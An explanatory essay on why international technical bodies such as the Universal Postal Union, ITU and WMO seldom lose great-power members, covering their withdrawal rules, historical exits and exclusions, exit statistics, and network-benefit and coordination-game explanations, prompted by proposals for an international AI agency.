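# Why technical coordination bodies such as the Universal Postal Union and the ITU rarely lose great powers, and whether an AI agency could match them

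## What the postal, telecommunication and weather bodies do, and how a state leaves them

The Universal Postal Union (UPU), the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) are intergovernmental organisations that maintain the common rules for international mail, telecommunications and weather observation. All three are now specialised agencies of the United Nations, but the ITU is eighty years older than the UN and the UPU about seventy. The WMO replaced an association of weather services about as old as the UPU. The three have kept nearly all their powerful members, while bodies with more ambitious aims have done worse. Germany, Italy and Japan left the League of Nations, and the United States has left UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, more than once. This contrast is newly relevant because governments and researchers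 are discussing an international agency for artificial intelligence, which would be of little use without the few states that lead the field.

### The problems that led states to found them

Before 1874, separate bilateral treaties governed letters sent abroad. Each postal administration along the way could charge for its own stretch, so the postage depended on the route as well as the distance. On 9 October 1874, twenty-two states meeting in Bern signed one treaty to cover them all. The consolidated treaty texts in the UPU's *Decisions of the 2025 Dubai Congress* (2025) still state its central idea, that the members form "a single postal territory". Each member must exchange mail with every other, and must carry mail passing between two other members much as it carries its own. The UPU has about 190 members. Any UN member may join by a formal declaration, while a country outside the UN needs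 the approval of two thirds of the existing members. A Congress of all members, with one vote each, meets roughly every four years to set the rules and the budget. Between Congresses, a Council of Administration of 41 members oversees the organisation, and a Postal Operations Council of 48 writes the detailed regulations. The members fund the UPU, and each chooses a contribution class to match its economic capacity, with the UN's scale of dues as the reference point. The least developed countries pay half a unit and the smallest island states a tenth of one. The UPU may spend no more than about 39.5 million Swiss francs a year from 2026 to 2029.

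The ITU began with the telegraph. In the 1850s, a clerk at the border often had to write out a telegram and hand it to a colleague from the neighbouring service, who keyed it in again on a different system. Twenty European states agreed in Paris in 1865 on common equipment, procedures and charges, and founded the International Telegraph Union to oversee them. The organisation later took in radio and adopted its present name in the 1930s. Radio stations on the same frequency can interfere with each other across a border. To prevent this, the ITU's constitution has it allocate bands of the radio spectrum to particular uses and register the frequencies and satellite orbits that states assign. The ITU also promotes worldwide technical standards and helps developing countries build networks. Its membership is about as large as the UPU's, on the same terms of entry. Companies and other organisations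 can join its technical work as "Sector Members", but only states vote at the conferences that make binding rules. A Plenipotentiary Conference of all member states, with one vote each, meets every four years to set policy and financial limits and to elect the Council and the Secretary-General. World radio conferences, normally three to four years apart, revise the Radio Regulations. Each state announces the class of contribution it will pay, and the Plenipotentiary Conference adds up the contribution units.

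Weather forecasters need observations from abroad because tomorrow's weather is usually over another country's territory today. The observations must arrive quickly and be comparable with the forecasters' own. In 1873 the heads of national weather services founded the International Meteorological Organization to agree on how to observe and report. It had no treaty until states gave it one in Washington on 11 October 1947, in the convention that opens the WMO's *Basic Documents No. 1* (2013). The WMO promotes networks of observing stations, rapid exchange of weather data and uniform methods of measurement. It too has about 190 members, but it has the unusual condition that a UN member must have a weather service before it can join. Territories with their own services can also be members, though they can't vote on treaty amendments, new members or the election of the president. Congress normally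 meets every four years and decides most matters by two thirds of the votes cast. It also caps spending and decides how the members divide it. The convention recommends that each member's chief delegate be the director of its weather service, so the directors still run much of the organization's business.

None of the three bodies gives a large state a veto or a heavier vote, so China's vote counts the same as Luxembourg's. Formal privilege therefore does little to explain why great powers stay in them.

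Two other UN agencies make useful comparisons. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) was created by the Chicago Convention of 1944, which came into force on 4 April 1947 and aims for civil aviation to develop "in a safe and orderly manner". ICAO sets the standards for aircraft, crews and navigation that states rely on when they admit one another's flights. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), created by a 1948 convention and based in London, sets rules for ship safety and pollution from ships. States apply those rules to ships under their own flag and check foreign ships against them in port.

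### How withdrawal works in law

A state leaves by "denouncing" the founding treaty, the legal term for ending its own participation. The United States did this in a single sentence in its October 2018 notice to the UPU, quoted in IPC's *United States of America to withdraw from the Universal Postal Union* (2018). The official who receives such a notice passes it on to the other members, and the membership ends a year later. Until then, the state keeps its vote and must still meet its obligations and pay its bills.

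| Body | Clause | Who receives the notice | When exit takes effect | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPU | Constitution, Article 13 (formerly 12) | Director General | One year after receipt | The leaver owes its contribution for the whole of the year in which it leaves |
| ITU | Constitution, Article 57 | Secretary-General | One year after receipt | One notice must end both the Constitution and the Convention that supplements it |
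| WMO | Convention, Article 30 | Secretary-General | Twelve months after notice | The notice must be in writing |
| ICAO | Chicago Convention, Article 95 | Government of the United States | One year after receipt | No notice during the convention's first three years, a bar that ran out in 1950 |

The UPU's withdrawal clause has two article numbers, which causes some confusion. It was Article 12 in the original constitution of 1964, which the British foreign ministry, now the FCDO (1966), printed in its treaty series, and much of the commentary still uses that number. The UPU's *Constitution of the Universal Postal Union* (2026), an unofficial text with the amendments up to 2021, and the version from the Dubai Congress both number it Article 13.

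These conditions are light. If the UPU received a notice on 15 October 2026, the state would cease to be a member on 15 October 2027 and would owe its contribution for all of 2027, including the ten or so weeks after its departure. The withdrawal rules contain no other financial penalty. The ITU's condition stops a state from keeping one half of the basic treaty while dropping the other. No clause in the table requires a departing state to give a reason or obtain anyone's consent.

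Other treaties are stricter. A state can leave the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons on three months' notice, but it must explain which "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. A withdrawal from UNESCO takes effect at the end of the calendar year after the one in which the state gives notice, so the wait is between one and two years. UNESCO's rules make it slightly harder to leave than the UPU, yet the United States has left UNESCO and stayed in the UPU.

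Rejoining is also easy. A UN member that had left the UPU or the ITU could accede again without a vote of the other members, and the same is true of the WMO if the state still had a weather service. A government that regretted leaving would have lost time and perhaps some goodwill. The rules on withdrawal therefore do little to explain why states stay in these organisations.

The one practical effect of the year between notice and exit is to give a state time to change its mind. Guatemala gave notice under the Chicago Convention on 13 June 1952, to take effect on 13 June 1953. It cancelled the notice on 8 December 1952, according to notes on the treaty's parties from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, so it never legally left.

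### Great powers, exits, threats and partial exits

In comparing these organisations, a *great power* is a state whose departure would change what the organisation can do. China is one in the UPU because so many of the world's small packets come from there. However, this test gives a different list for each organisation. Liberia and Panama register a very large share of the world's merchant fleet, so either could damage the IMO by leaving, but nobody would call them great powers in any other setting. Analysts may also be tempted to decide that a state was important only after seeing whether it left. Counts for the years after 1945 therefore use a fixed list, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council: China, France, Russia (before 1991 the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom and the United States. The list is crude and leaves out Germany, India and Japan, but analysts cannot adjust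 it to suit the result.

*Exit* means formal withdrawal that takes legal effect. For example, the United States exited UNESCO on 31 December 1984, after giving notice in December 1983. Missing a meeting does not count as exit, nor does announcing a withdrawal in a speech without then giving notice.

An *exit threat* is a notice or warning of withdrawal that a state gives to obtain a change, whether or not it then leaves. The American notice to the UPU in 2018 was an exit threat, because the United States wanted different charges for the delivery of foreign packets. Some cases are hard to classify because the definition depends on the state's purpose. Guatemala's notice of 1952 was certainly not an exit, but whether it was a threat cannot be determined from the dates alone, without knowing what, if anything, Guatemala was asking for.

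In a *partial exit*, a state remains a member but refuses particular rules, withholds its dues or moves the work to another forum. At a 2012 ITU conference in Dubai, the United States, the United Kingdom and several dozen other states declined to sign revised telecommunication regulations, but all of them stayed in the ITU.

The treaties give members a fair amount of room to opt out of less central obligations. According to the UPU's *Overview of the Acts of the Union*, members can make no reservations to the Constitution or to the General Regulations, which govern how the organisation works, and the Convention, which contains the rules for letters and parcels, binds every member. A separate agreement on postal payments binds only the states that join it, and they can leave it while remaining in the UPU. A member can seek an exemption from a rule in the Convention, but it has to justify the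 request and win the same majority that the Convention itself needs. The ITU is more permissive. A revision of its binding regulations takes effect only for states that consent to it, although a state that has signed a revision counts as having consented if it doesn't announce its decision within thirty-six months.

A WMO member that finds a technical resolution impracticable must notify the Secretary-General, give its reasons, and state whether the difficulty is temporary or final. A poor country without the instruments for a new kind of measurement would use this procedure in good faith, and it would be odd to say that it had partly left the organisation. If a rich country had the instruments but filed the same notice because it disliked the resolution, that would be a partial exit presented as a technical difficulty. The two notices would look the same, so whether one counts as a partial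 exit has to depend on whether the state was able to comply.

A UPU member whose arrears reach two years' contributions loses its vote and its eligibility for the union's two councils, unless it covers the debt with credits that other members owe it or keeps to a repayment plan. It remains a member, and the sanction does not affect its mail. The WMO's Congress has wider discretion and may suspend a defaulting member's rights and privileges until it pays.

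A great power with a grievance can therefore refuse a rule, withhold its dues, threaten to leave, or withdraw. To withdraw, it needs only to send a letter, and it can be out within a year. It does not have to give a reason, and it keeps the right to return. Governments have withdrawn from other organisations that were no easier to leave. Why would a state that quits other bodies stay in these?

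## The membership record: who left, who stayed out and who was shut out

The claim that these organisations almost never lose a major member holds only if "lose" means formal withdrawal. No permanent member of the Security Council has completed a withdrawal from the UPU, the ITU, the WMO or the IMO since 1945. The only one to leave ICAO was the Republic of China, in 1951, while it still held China's seat at the United Nations.

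Great powers have far more often stayed out or been shut out than left. The United States did not belong to the International Telegraph Union, the ITU's forerunner, and the Soviet Union stayed out of ICAO until 1970. The government in Beijing did not secure China's seat in any of the five until the 1970s. Members of the UPU and the ITU also shut out South Africa, which is not on the fixed list of great powers, but its case shows that members can exclude a state that has not asked to leave.

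| Body | Exits by a permanent member since 1945 | Permanent members that joined late | Beijing takes up China's seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| UPU | None | China (1914) | April 1972 |
| ITU | None | China (1920), United States (1930s) | May 1972 |
| WMO | None | None | February 1972 |
| ICAO | Republic of China (1951, back in 1954) | Soviet Union (1970) | 1971–1974 |
| IMO | None | None | 1973 |

### Who held China's seat

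In 1949 the Communists won the Chinese civil war and founded the People's Republic. The government of the Republic of China retreated to Taiwan but kept China's seat at the UN until 1971. Each technical organisation had to decide which government represented China.

In May 1950 the UPU's executive committee, meeting in Montreux, recognised Beijing's delegate in view of the UPU's "technical character" and the actual situation in China, according to *Universal Postal Union* (2009), a summary of the meeting put online by Cambridge University Press. That December, Beijing notified the UPU that it would follow the 1947 postal convention. But in April 1951 the government on Taiwan took over China's seat, and Beijing suspended its ties with the union. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *China's Relation with the Universal Post Union* (2003), calls this a usurpation. Beijing regained the seat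 on 13 April 1972, less than six months after the UN General Assembly voted to give it China's place there. It also regained China's seat at the WMO on 24 February 1972 and at the ITU that May, according to the ministry's *China and World Meteorological Organization (WMO)* (2002) and *China's Relation with International Telecommunication Union* (2003).

China was a member of the UPU throughout, and nobody sent a notice of withdrawal. But the government that ran the post in the world's most populous country had no vote there for twenty-one years, which a count of withdrawals doesn't show. The argument from the UPU's technical character had also lasted less than a year once Cold War politics entered the committee's discussions.

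The Republic of China withdrew from ICAO. The United States, as depositary of the Chicago Convention, received its notice on 31 May 1950, and the withdrawal took effect a year later, according to the United Nations Treaty Series entry *Convention on the International Civil Aviation Organization* (1954). The Republic of China ratified the convention again in December 1953 and rejoined on 1 January 1954, after two years and seven months outside. *China's Relation with International Civil Aviation Organization* (2003), by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, omits the withdrawal and return, moving from the ratification of 1946 to ICAO's recognition of Beijing in 1971. Beijing didn't accept the convention until 15 February 1974, in a letter that ICAO quotes in its list of parties.

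The Republic of China, which left ICAO in 1951, is on the fixed list of great powers because it was a permanent member of the Security Council. But it had lost the mainland, and its departure took away little more than the airspace around Taiwan, so it would fail the test of whether its leaving changed what ICAO could do. The exit still counts, but it is weak evidence about what a government in control of a large country would do.

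### Great powers that stayed out

Russia and the United States both attended the postal congress of 1874, according to the history in the Universal Postal Union's *Constitution & General Regulations*. But the United States didn't join the telegraph union founded in 1865. Most of the founding governments ran their own telegraph services, whereas private companies ran the American ones. The United States became a member only after a conference in Madrid in 1932 had combined the telegraph and radio treaties in a single convention and created the ITU. The telegraph union therefore operated for more than sixty years without the country that became the world's largest economy. American companies still exchanged telegrams with Europe, which suggests that a country could get much of the benefit without being a member, provided its companies followed the common procedures.

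The Soviet Union stayed out of ICAO for the organisation's first twenty-three years. It deposited its instrument of adherence on 15 October 1970 and became the 120th member on 14 November, according to ICAO's *The second official emblem*, a page on the organisation's postal history. *May Join Air Organisation* (1967), a wire report printed in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, contains one possible reason for the delay. The reporter expected the Soviet Union to join within the year and noted that it would have to disclose details of its airline and airfields. A short news item can't establish the motive, but a state that treated its airfields as military secrets would have had good reason to hesitate. The Soviet Union could still run international flights without being a member. Aeroflot began flying to New York in 1968 under a bilateral agreement with the United States.

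Once it had decided to join, the Soviet Union took an active part in ICAO. On 30 October 1970, before its membership took effect, it asked for Russian to become an ICAO language, and the Assembly agreed the following summer.

These absences differ from exits because a state that never joined hasn't built its airports or telegraph offices around the common rules, so it has less to dismantle. But they do count against the strong claim that no great power can manage outside these bodies, since two did so for decades, in telegraphy and in aviation.

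### States that the members shut out

According to WIPO's notes on parties, the states defeated in the Second World War each needed a resolution of the Assembly to join ICAO, not just a declaration. Italy began participating in 1947, Japan in 1953 and West Germany in 1956. The Universal Postal Union was more accommodating. Its *Universal Postal Convention* of 1947 lists Germany as a party and came with a protocol for countries "momentarily prevented from adhering".

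South Africa is the hardest case, since members tried several times to remove it over apartheid. The ITU's Plenipotentiary Conference barred its government from all the union's meetings in 1973 and repeated the decision in 1982 and 1989. The bar stayed in force until 1994, according to the ITU. The UPU's Congress did the same in 1974, citing the ITU's decision as one of its reasons, and voted in 1979 to expel South Africa from the union. The Universal Postal Union's *Compendium of Congress decisions* (1985) contains the texts of the 1974 and 1979 decisions and lists a further resolution of 1984 to exclude the country.

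The legal basis for expelling South Africa was doubtful. West Germany condemned apartheid in 1984 but entered a reservation to the new resolution because the UPU's constitution "contains no provision permitting the exclusion" of a member, according to congress papers held by the Reagan Library (2022). Other members had already made this objection by 1982, when African governments complained in *CM/Res.917 (XXXVIII)*, published by AfricanLII, about a campaign to readmit South Africa on the pretext that the expulsion was unconstitutional. The Congress had to vote again in 1984, which suggests that the 1979 expulsion had not settled the matter. This may be partly because a UN member can join the UPU by declaration, and South Africa never lost its UN membership.

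An organisation can therefore lose a member that never chose to leave, and a good record on withdrawals does not measure that risk. No majority has expelled a permanent member of the Security Council from any of the five bodies. In the nearest recent case, Russia failed to win election in 2022 to the ICAO Council seat it had held continuously, but it remained a member of the organisation. Russia had begun its full-scale invasion of Ukraine that year.

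### How often states leave international organisations

The political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas have assembled the fullest record of departures in *Exit from International Organizations* (2025). Their policy brief summarising it, *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026), reports 488 exits since 1914, including suspensions imposed by other members, across 198 countries and 534 organisations. About four fifths of the exits were voluntary, and the 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022 average three or four a year. The rate has not risen in recent years. The record covers only organisations with a treaty, at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings. The researchers found most of the cases by searching news archives, so they may have missed some quiet departures from obscure bodies.

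Three or four withdrawals a year is very few. Even if the world had only 5,000 memberships at any time (ten members in each of 500 organisations), the average membership would end in withdrawal less than once in a thousand years. At that rate, there would be about a three in four chance that none of five states would leave the UPU in 75 years. Most organisations would have a clean record with most of their members. The UPU's record is remarkable only because great powers, above all the United States, leave organisations more often than the average member does.

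Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that a state is more likely to withdraw when its preferred policies have diverged from those of the other members, and when its power is declining relative to theirs. A declining state has reason to press its demands while it still has leverage. On their account, withdrawal is usually a last attempt to bargain. By some calculations, about 90 per cent of threats to leave are not carried out, and about half of the states that do leave later return. Since most threats end this way, the fact that the United States didn't carry out its 2018 threat to leave the UPU isn't by itself a sign that the union is unusually good at keeping its members.

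The same research finds that withdrawal is not consistently linked to nationalist or populist governments, or to how much authority an organisation has over its members. Other political scientists dispute both findings. The dispute about authority matters here because one rival explanation for the membership record is that technical bodies require little of their members. That explanation would be much weaker if authority made no difference to exits.

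Most of these predictors describe states, but the puzzle is why states leave some organisations and stay in others, such as the UPU. A government whose views have drifted from everyone else's should be more inclined to leave all its organisations, including the UPU. The predictors therefore help to explain why the United States has withdrawn so often, but not why it left UNESCO and stayed in the ITU.

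Losing a member does not usually end an organisation either. In a separate article, *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (2024), von Borzyskowski and Vabulas doubt that withdrawals generally have this effect, although their brief adds that the risk does rise when founding members leave. The UPU could presumably have carried on without the United States, with some loss to both.

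### The American list of January 2026

In February 2025 President Trump ordered a review of every intergovernmental organisation the United States belonged to. On 7 January 2026 he signed a memorandum directing his government to withdraw from 66 bodies, 35 of them outside the UN and 31 within it. The full list, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), doesn't include the UPU, the ITU, the WMO, ICAO or the IMO.

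The United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas count only a handful of them among the 66 on the list. Most of the other non-UN entries are forums, coalitions or funds. Some of the UN entries, such as the UN University, have no member states, so the United States can't withdraw from them in the usual sense. For UN bodies, the memorandum defines withdrawal as ending participation or funding "to the extent permitted by law".

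Technical work did not keep organisations off Trump's list, however. The list includes the International Lead and Zinc Study Group, which compiles statistics on the two metals, the International Cotton Advisory Committee, a forum of European road research laboratories, and the agreement through which governments share information about piracy and armed robbery at sea in Asia. The listed body closest to the five is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which the WMO founded jointly with the UN's environment programme. The United States can leave the panel and still exchange weather observations through the WMO. It must therefore have a narrower reason for staying in the WMO than a general respect for scientific or technical cooperation.

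By late March 2026, the United States had also left the World Health Organization and was due to leave UNESCO on 31 December, both under earlier decisions. It had not added any of the five to its departures. But Trump wrote in the memorandum that his review of the Secretary of State's further findings "remains ongoing", so a second list could include any of these bodies.

### How much a record without exits can prove

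Five great powers have each belonged to the WMO, or had a seat there, for about 75 years, which makes about 375 state-years without an exit.

If each state has the same chance *p* of leaving in any year, independent of other states and years, the chance of no exits in *n* state-years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent, because at any higher value the chance of at least one exit would exceed 95 per cent. The bound is about 3/*n*, so for 375 state-years it is about 0.8 per cent a year.

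At a risk of 0.8 per cent a year, a state has about a one-in-three chance of leaving within fifty years (1 − 0.992^50 ≈ 0.33), and the chance that at least one of the five leaves is above 80 per cent. These figures are upper limits, and the true risk could be close to zero. A perfect record over 75 years is consistent both with a body that great powers would never leave and with one that each would leave about once in a century.

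The Beijing government was outside the UPU for twenty-one years, so it could not have left during that time. Excluding those years leaves 354 state-years and raises the bound only slightly, to 0.85 per cent. ICAO's great powers have roughly 370 state-years of membership since 1947, not counting the Soviet Union's long absence and the Republic of China's short one. Because ICAO has had one exit, the multiplier for its bound is about 4.7 instead of 3.

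| Case | State-years | Exits | Upper bound per year | Chance that a given state leaves within 50 years, at that bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five seats for 75 years | 375 | 0 | 0.8% | 33% |
| UPU, without the years when Beijing was shut out | 354 | 0 | 0.85% | 35% |
| ICAO, with the exit of 1951 | about 370 | 1 | 1.3% | 47% |
| Five states that always act together | 75 | 0 | 4% | 86% |

The last row drops the weakest assumption, that the draws are independent. States respond to the same wars and crises, and to each other. The United Kingdom left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, and eight more states had followed by 2017. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that exits by powerful states make other exits more likely. If the five great powers always moved together, there would be only 75 independent observations, one per year, and the bound would be about 4 per cent. The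 right figure presumably lies between the first row and the last. None of those years included a world war, so they are weak evidence of what the members would do in one.

Adding the five organisations together does little to enlarge the sample, because the same foreign ministry decides on all of them. In January 2026, for example, a single review covered 66 bodies at once. The choice of examples also biases the sample, since people cite the UPU and the ITU because their members stayed.

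### Governments that left other bodies and kept these

Better evidence comes from governments that were leaving other organisations at the time. A government hostile to international cooperation in general should leave every international organisation. If it leaves some and stays in others within the same few years, the reason has to be something about the organisations or its dealings with them.

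Japan and Germany announced in 1933 that they were leaving the League of Nations, and Italy did so in 1937. All three were still parties to the Universal Postal Union's *Universal Postal Convention* (1939), concluded months before the war in Europe began. They would soon be fighting most of their fellow members. Japan's entry also covered Korea, then under Japanese rule and listed as Chosen. The convention doesn't show whether the three also kept their telegraph memberships, so this comparison covers only the post.

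The Soviet Union behaved similarly after the war. Between 1949 and 1952, it and seven other East European states left several global organisations, including the World Health Organization and the UN's food and agriculture agency, though not all eight had belonged to every one. These withdrawals fell in the second of the two early peaks that von Borzyskowski and Vabulas identify. The Soviet Union stayed in the UPU, the ITU and the WMO but was outside ICAO throughout those years, so it was choosing among technical bodies as well as between technical and political ones.

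The United States, the third case, will have left UNESCO three times by the end of 2026 if the latest withdrawal takes effect, but it has never left the UPU, the ITU or the WMO. Three cases are too few to estimate how often great powers leave, and they don't show which feature of the postal, telecommunication and weather bodies kept these countries in. But Japan, Germany and Italy had little in common politically with the Soviet Union or the United States, and each of the five governments left some organisations while staying in others that it was free to leave on broadly similar terms.

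## Network benefits and coordination: the argument that leaving hurts the leaver

The usual explanation for this pattern is that a state which leaves the postal or telecommunication union damages its own connections to everyone else, while a state which leaves UNESCO gives up little that it can't provide for itself. The argument has four premises:

1. The organisation supplies a *network benefit*, meaning a benefit to each member that grows as more members use the same system.
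2. The benefit is *excludable*, so the members can withhold it from a state outside the organisation.
3. The state has no *outside option* that replaces the benefit at an acceptable cost. An outside option is whatever the state could obtain after leaving, through bilateral agreements, private suppliers or a rival body.
4. The government weighs these costs when it decides.

If all four are true, the government stays, even if it dislikes many of the rules. Each is open to objection, and most of the objections apply more strongly to great powers than to small states.

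### How a network benefit works

The idea comes from the economics of telephones and computers. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, studied products that become more useful to each buyer as more people buy them. A telephone is a direct example, since its owner can call only people who also have one. The effect is indirect for personal computers, because more owners lead to more software. The size of the network depends on which systems work together. Subscribers to two telephone companies form one network only if the companies' lines connect. The UPU is like an agreement among some 190 telephone companies to connect their lines.

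In Katz and Shapiro's model, a buyer values the product at *r* + *v*(*y*), where *r* is its basic worth to that buyer, *y* is the number of users the buyer expects the network to have, and *v*(*y*) is the value of being connected to them. They assume that *v* rises with *y* by smaller and smaller amounts, so the thousandth user adds less than the tenth. This matters for large countries, which already have large networks at home.

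Suppose, for illustration, that each user of a network with *y* users gets a benefit of *v*(*y*) = √*y*, and that the world has 100 users, of whom 25 live in a great power and one in a small state. When everyone is connected, each user gets √100 = 10. If the small state loses its connection to the rest of the world, its one user's benefit falls by nine tenths, to 1. If the great power loses its connection, its users can still reach one another, so each gets √25 = 5, half as much as before.

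The great power's exit also hurts the other users more. The benefit to each of the remaining 75 falls from 10 to about 8.7, a combined loss of about 100. If the small state leaves, the remaining 99 lose about 5 between them. The square root is arbitrary, but with any function of the shape that Katz and Shapiro assume, the larger country loses a smaller share of its benefit by leaving and reduces the others' benefit by more.

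A network benefit grows for existing users as new ones join, which distinguishes it from a public good or a club good. A *public good*, such as the beam of a lighthouse, is open to everyone, and one ship's use of it leaves no less for the next, but more ships don't make the beam more useful to the first. The owners of a *club good*, such as a private swimming pool, can keep outsiders away, and beyond a certain number each new member makes the pool worse for the rest. A network benefit may or may not be open to outsiders. English, for example, becomes more useful as more people speak it, yet nobody can stop a country from teaching it. If outsiders can get a network benefit, it gives a state no reason to remain a member of any organization.

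One objection to the first premise is that the benefit may come from the common practice and not from the organisation. *The Economics of Convention* (Young 1996) defines a convention as a pattern of behaviour that is "customary, expected and self-enforcing", and gives the rules of the road as an example. Motorists benefit from everyone's driving on the same side without having to join an international body. If the exchange of letters is a convention in this sense, the post would keep crossing borders even if the UPU closed. The objection is good where the rules are old and settled, but weaker where states have to keep making new ones. Each generation of satellites needs frequencies and orbits, for example, and a state that had left the ITU would have no vote on the rules for them.

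### Why some common rules need no enforcement

In a *coordination problem*, each state wants to follow the same rule as the others, though they may disagree about which rule. Suppose states A and B have to choose between two formats for customs labels, and each prefers the one it already uses. In each cell of the table, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B uses format 1 | B uses format 2 |
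|---|---|---|
| **A uses format 1** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses format 2** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Suppose they agree on format 1. B would have preferred format 2, but switching alone would cut its payoff from 2 to 0. A has even less reason to switch, so the agreement holds without inspectors or penalties.

In a *restraint problem*, everyone gains if all hold back, but each gains more by being the only one to break the rule. An agreement between A and B to limit their catches in a shared sea is an example.

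| | B keeps to the limit | B overfishes |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps to the limit** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A overfishes** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps to the limit, A gets 4 by overfishing and only 3 by keeping to the limit too. If B overfishes, A gets 2 by overfishing and 1 by keeping to the limit. A therefore does better to overfish whatever B does, and B is in the same position. They end up with 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping to the limit. Game theorists call this the Prisoners' Dilemma.

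Stein (1982), in *Coordination and collaboration*, used this distinction to explain why international arrangements differ. He treated radio and air traffic conventions as solutions to coordination problems, and arms limits and the International Coffee Agreement, which divided up the coffee market, as attempts to solve restraint problems. Stein argued that coordination enforces itself, while restraint requires some way to detect cheating and secure compliance. For him, a rule is self-enforcing only if breaking it immediately harms the violator, and the harm comes from the violator's own act rather than from anyone's response to it. Radio frequency rules meet this test because a station that moves onto an occupied frequency spoils its own signal as well as its neighbour's.

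In *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, Snidal (1985) extended the comparison to more than two states, repeated rounds and unequal power. He found that the two problems differ in how stable and adaptable the resulting arrangements are, how much formal organisation they need and what part a dominant state plays. He also warned against treating the Prisoners' Dilemma as the only problem of cooperation.

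States can sometimes sustain restraint if they meet the same problem every year. Suppose A and B would each respond to one breach by overfishing forever. A state that breaks the limit then gains 1 this year (4 instead of 3) and loses 1 in every later year (2 instead of 3). If the state values each year's payoff at a fraction δ of the previous year's, the later losses are worth δ/(1 − δ) today. They match or exceed the gain when δ is at least one half, so two patient states that can observe each other's catches could keep the agreement. Stein doubted that international politics often meets such conditions, because states worry about their survival and the stakes are usually too high to risk being cheated. Even where it does, the fishing agreement depends on monitoring and a credible threat of retaliation, whereas the agreement on customs labels needs neither.

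Negotiators can also turn a restraint problem into a coordination problem by changing the payoffs. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with states that stayed outside it. Suppose a similar restriction applied to a state that overfished while the other kept to the limit, and lowered its payoff from 4 to 2. The state would then do better by also keeping to the limit, which gives it 3. Each state would prefer to hold back if it expected the other to, though both might still overfish if each expected the other to do so.

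Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, objects to sorting agreements into these two kinds, because almost all involve bargaining over terms and then a problem of enforcing them. He accepts that a very few, such as air traffic control guidelines, may largely enforce themselves. The UPU fits the usual pattern fairly well. Its agreements are partly self-enforcing because all its members want letters to arrive, but members also pay each other for delivery, and each would gain by paying less or paying late.

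### How states settle which rule to follow

Two states may both need a single label format, but the one they choose will suit one of them better. Krasner (1991), in *Global Communications and National Power*, argued that most disputes over communications are of this kind. The states have already reached the Pareto frontier, where no state can gain unless another loses, and their relative power decides which point on it they choose. In radio broadcasting and remote sensing (observing the ground from satellites), power was lopsided and states disagreed about basic principles, so they agreed on no common regime. They did create one for the radio spectrum, because no state could settle its allocation alone, and the regime's rules changed as national power changed.

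An outside option is one source of that power. Suppose B has a private arrangement worth 2.5. Under format 1 it gets only 2 from cooperating with A, so it can credibly threaten to leave. A would get nothing without B and 2 under format 2, so A is better off giving way. If B's alternative were worth only 1, A could safely ignore the threat. A state can therefore win a better rule by threatening to leave, without actually leaving, which fits the finding by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas that withdrawal is usually an attempt to bargain.

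Fearon adds that states bargain harder when they expect an agreement to last, because a favourable rule is then worth more. By this reasoning, we should expect members of a durable body such as the ITU to fight bitterly over its rules, so a bitter conference is poor evidence that anyone is about to leave.

### Whether the other members would shut a leaver out

Much of what technical organisations produce is text, and a state can keep following a published standard after it leaves. The American telegraph companies managed without membership for decades. Leaving does, however, end the other members' obligation to deal with the state. A foreign postal operator could still accept its letters, but it would no longer have to, and it might charge more.

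This part of the argument relies on a threat to disconnect the leaver, which the other members may not want to carry out. In the example with 100 users, the others lose about 5 if they disconnect the small state and about 100 if they disconnect the great power. The small state therefore has good reason to fear exclusion, while the great power can reasonably expect the others to look for a way to keep it connected. The penalty also fails Stein's test of self-enforcement because it depends on the other members' decision.

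However, a state can lose its connections without anyone deciding to punish it. If a treaty supplies the legal basis for accepting foreign mail, that basis lapses when the withdrawal takes effect, and someone has to negotiate a new one before the mail can be accepted again. Post offices willing to take the letters may still lack agreed prices or the authority to handle them. An excluded great power would therefore probably face a period of disruption and then worse terms with some partners, with permanent isolation much less likely.

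### Why some fields have rival bodies and others do not

Lipscy, in *Renegotiating the World Order*, compares international organisations to firms, which face more competition in some markets than in others. Development aid is competitive, because a government that wants to build a road can ask another government, a private donor or any of several development banks. Managing an international financial crisis favours a single organisation, because the work involves monitoring financial institutions worldwide, raising large sums at short notice and giving political cover for unpopular conditions. A dissatisfied member of an aid organisation can therefore credibly threaten to leave, which forces the organisation to adapt or become irrelevant, whereas an organisation that manages crises can keep dissatisfied members for years.

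Lipscy tests the theory by comparing the World Bank, which lends for development, with the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial crisis. They make a good comparison because they have much else in common. *Explaining Institutional Change* (2015), an article by Lipscy, also relies on this similarity. In the early 1980s Japan began to press both organisations for more votes, more Japanese staff and more respect for its ideas about development, and threatened to withhold money if it didn't get them. It achieved its aims much faster at the World Bank. This is good evidence that outside options affect how members bargain, but only indirect evidence about exit, because Japan left neither organisation.

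Under Lipscy's theory, an organisation may keep its members because it has adapted to what they want, or because they are unhappy with it but have nowhere else to go. Competition could also make an organisation less effective without reducing its membership, since it might keep every member by asking less of them. Pratt (2018), in *Race to the Bottom?*, argues that when states shop between institutions that are close substitutes, those institutions generally change their members' policies less.

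The need for wide coverage should make a rival harder to establish, but some technical bodies need it more than others. A weather organisation that covered half the world would leave its forecasters with large gaps in their maps, whereas twenty rich countries could probably exchange most of their valuable mail among themselves. The premise that members have no outside option is therefore safer for weather than for mail.

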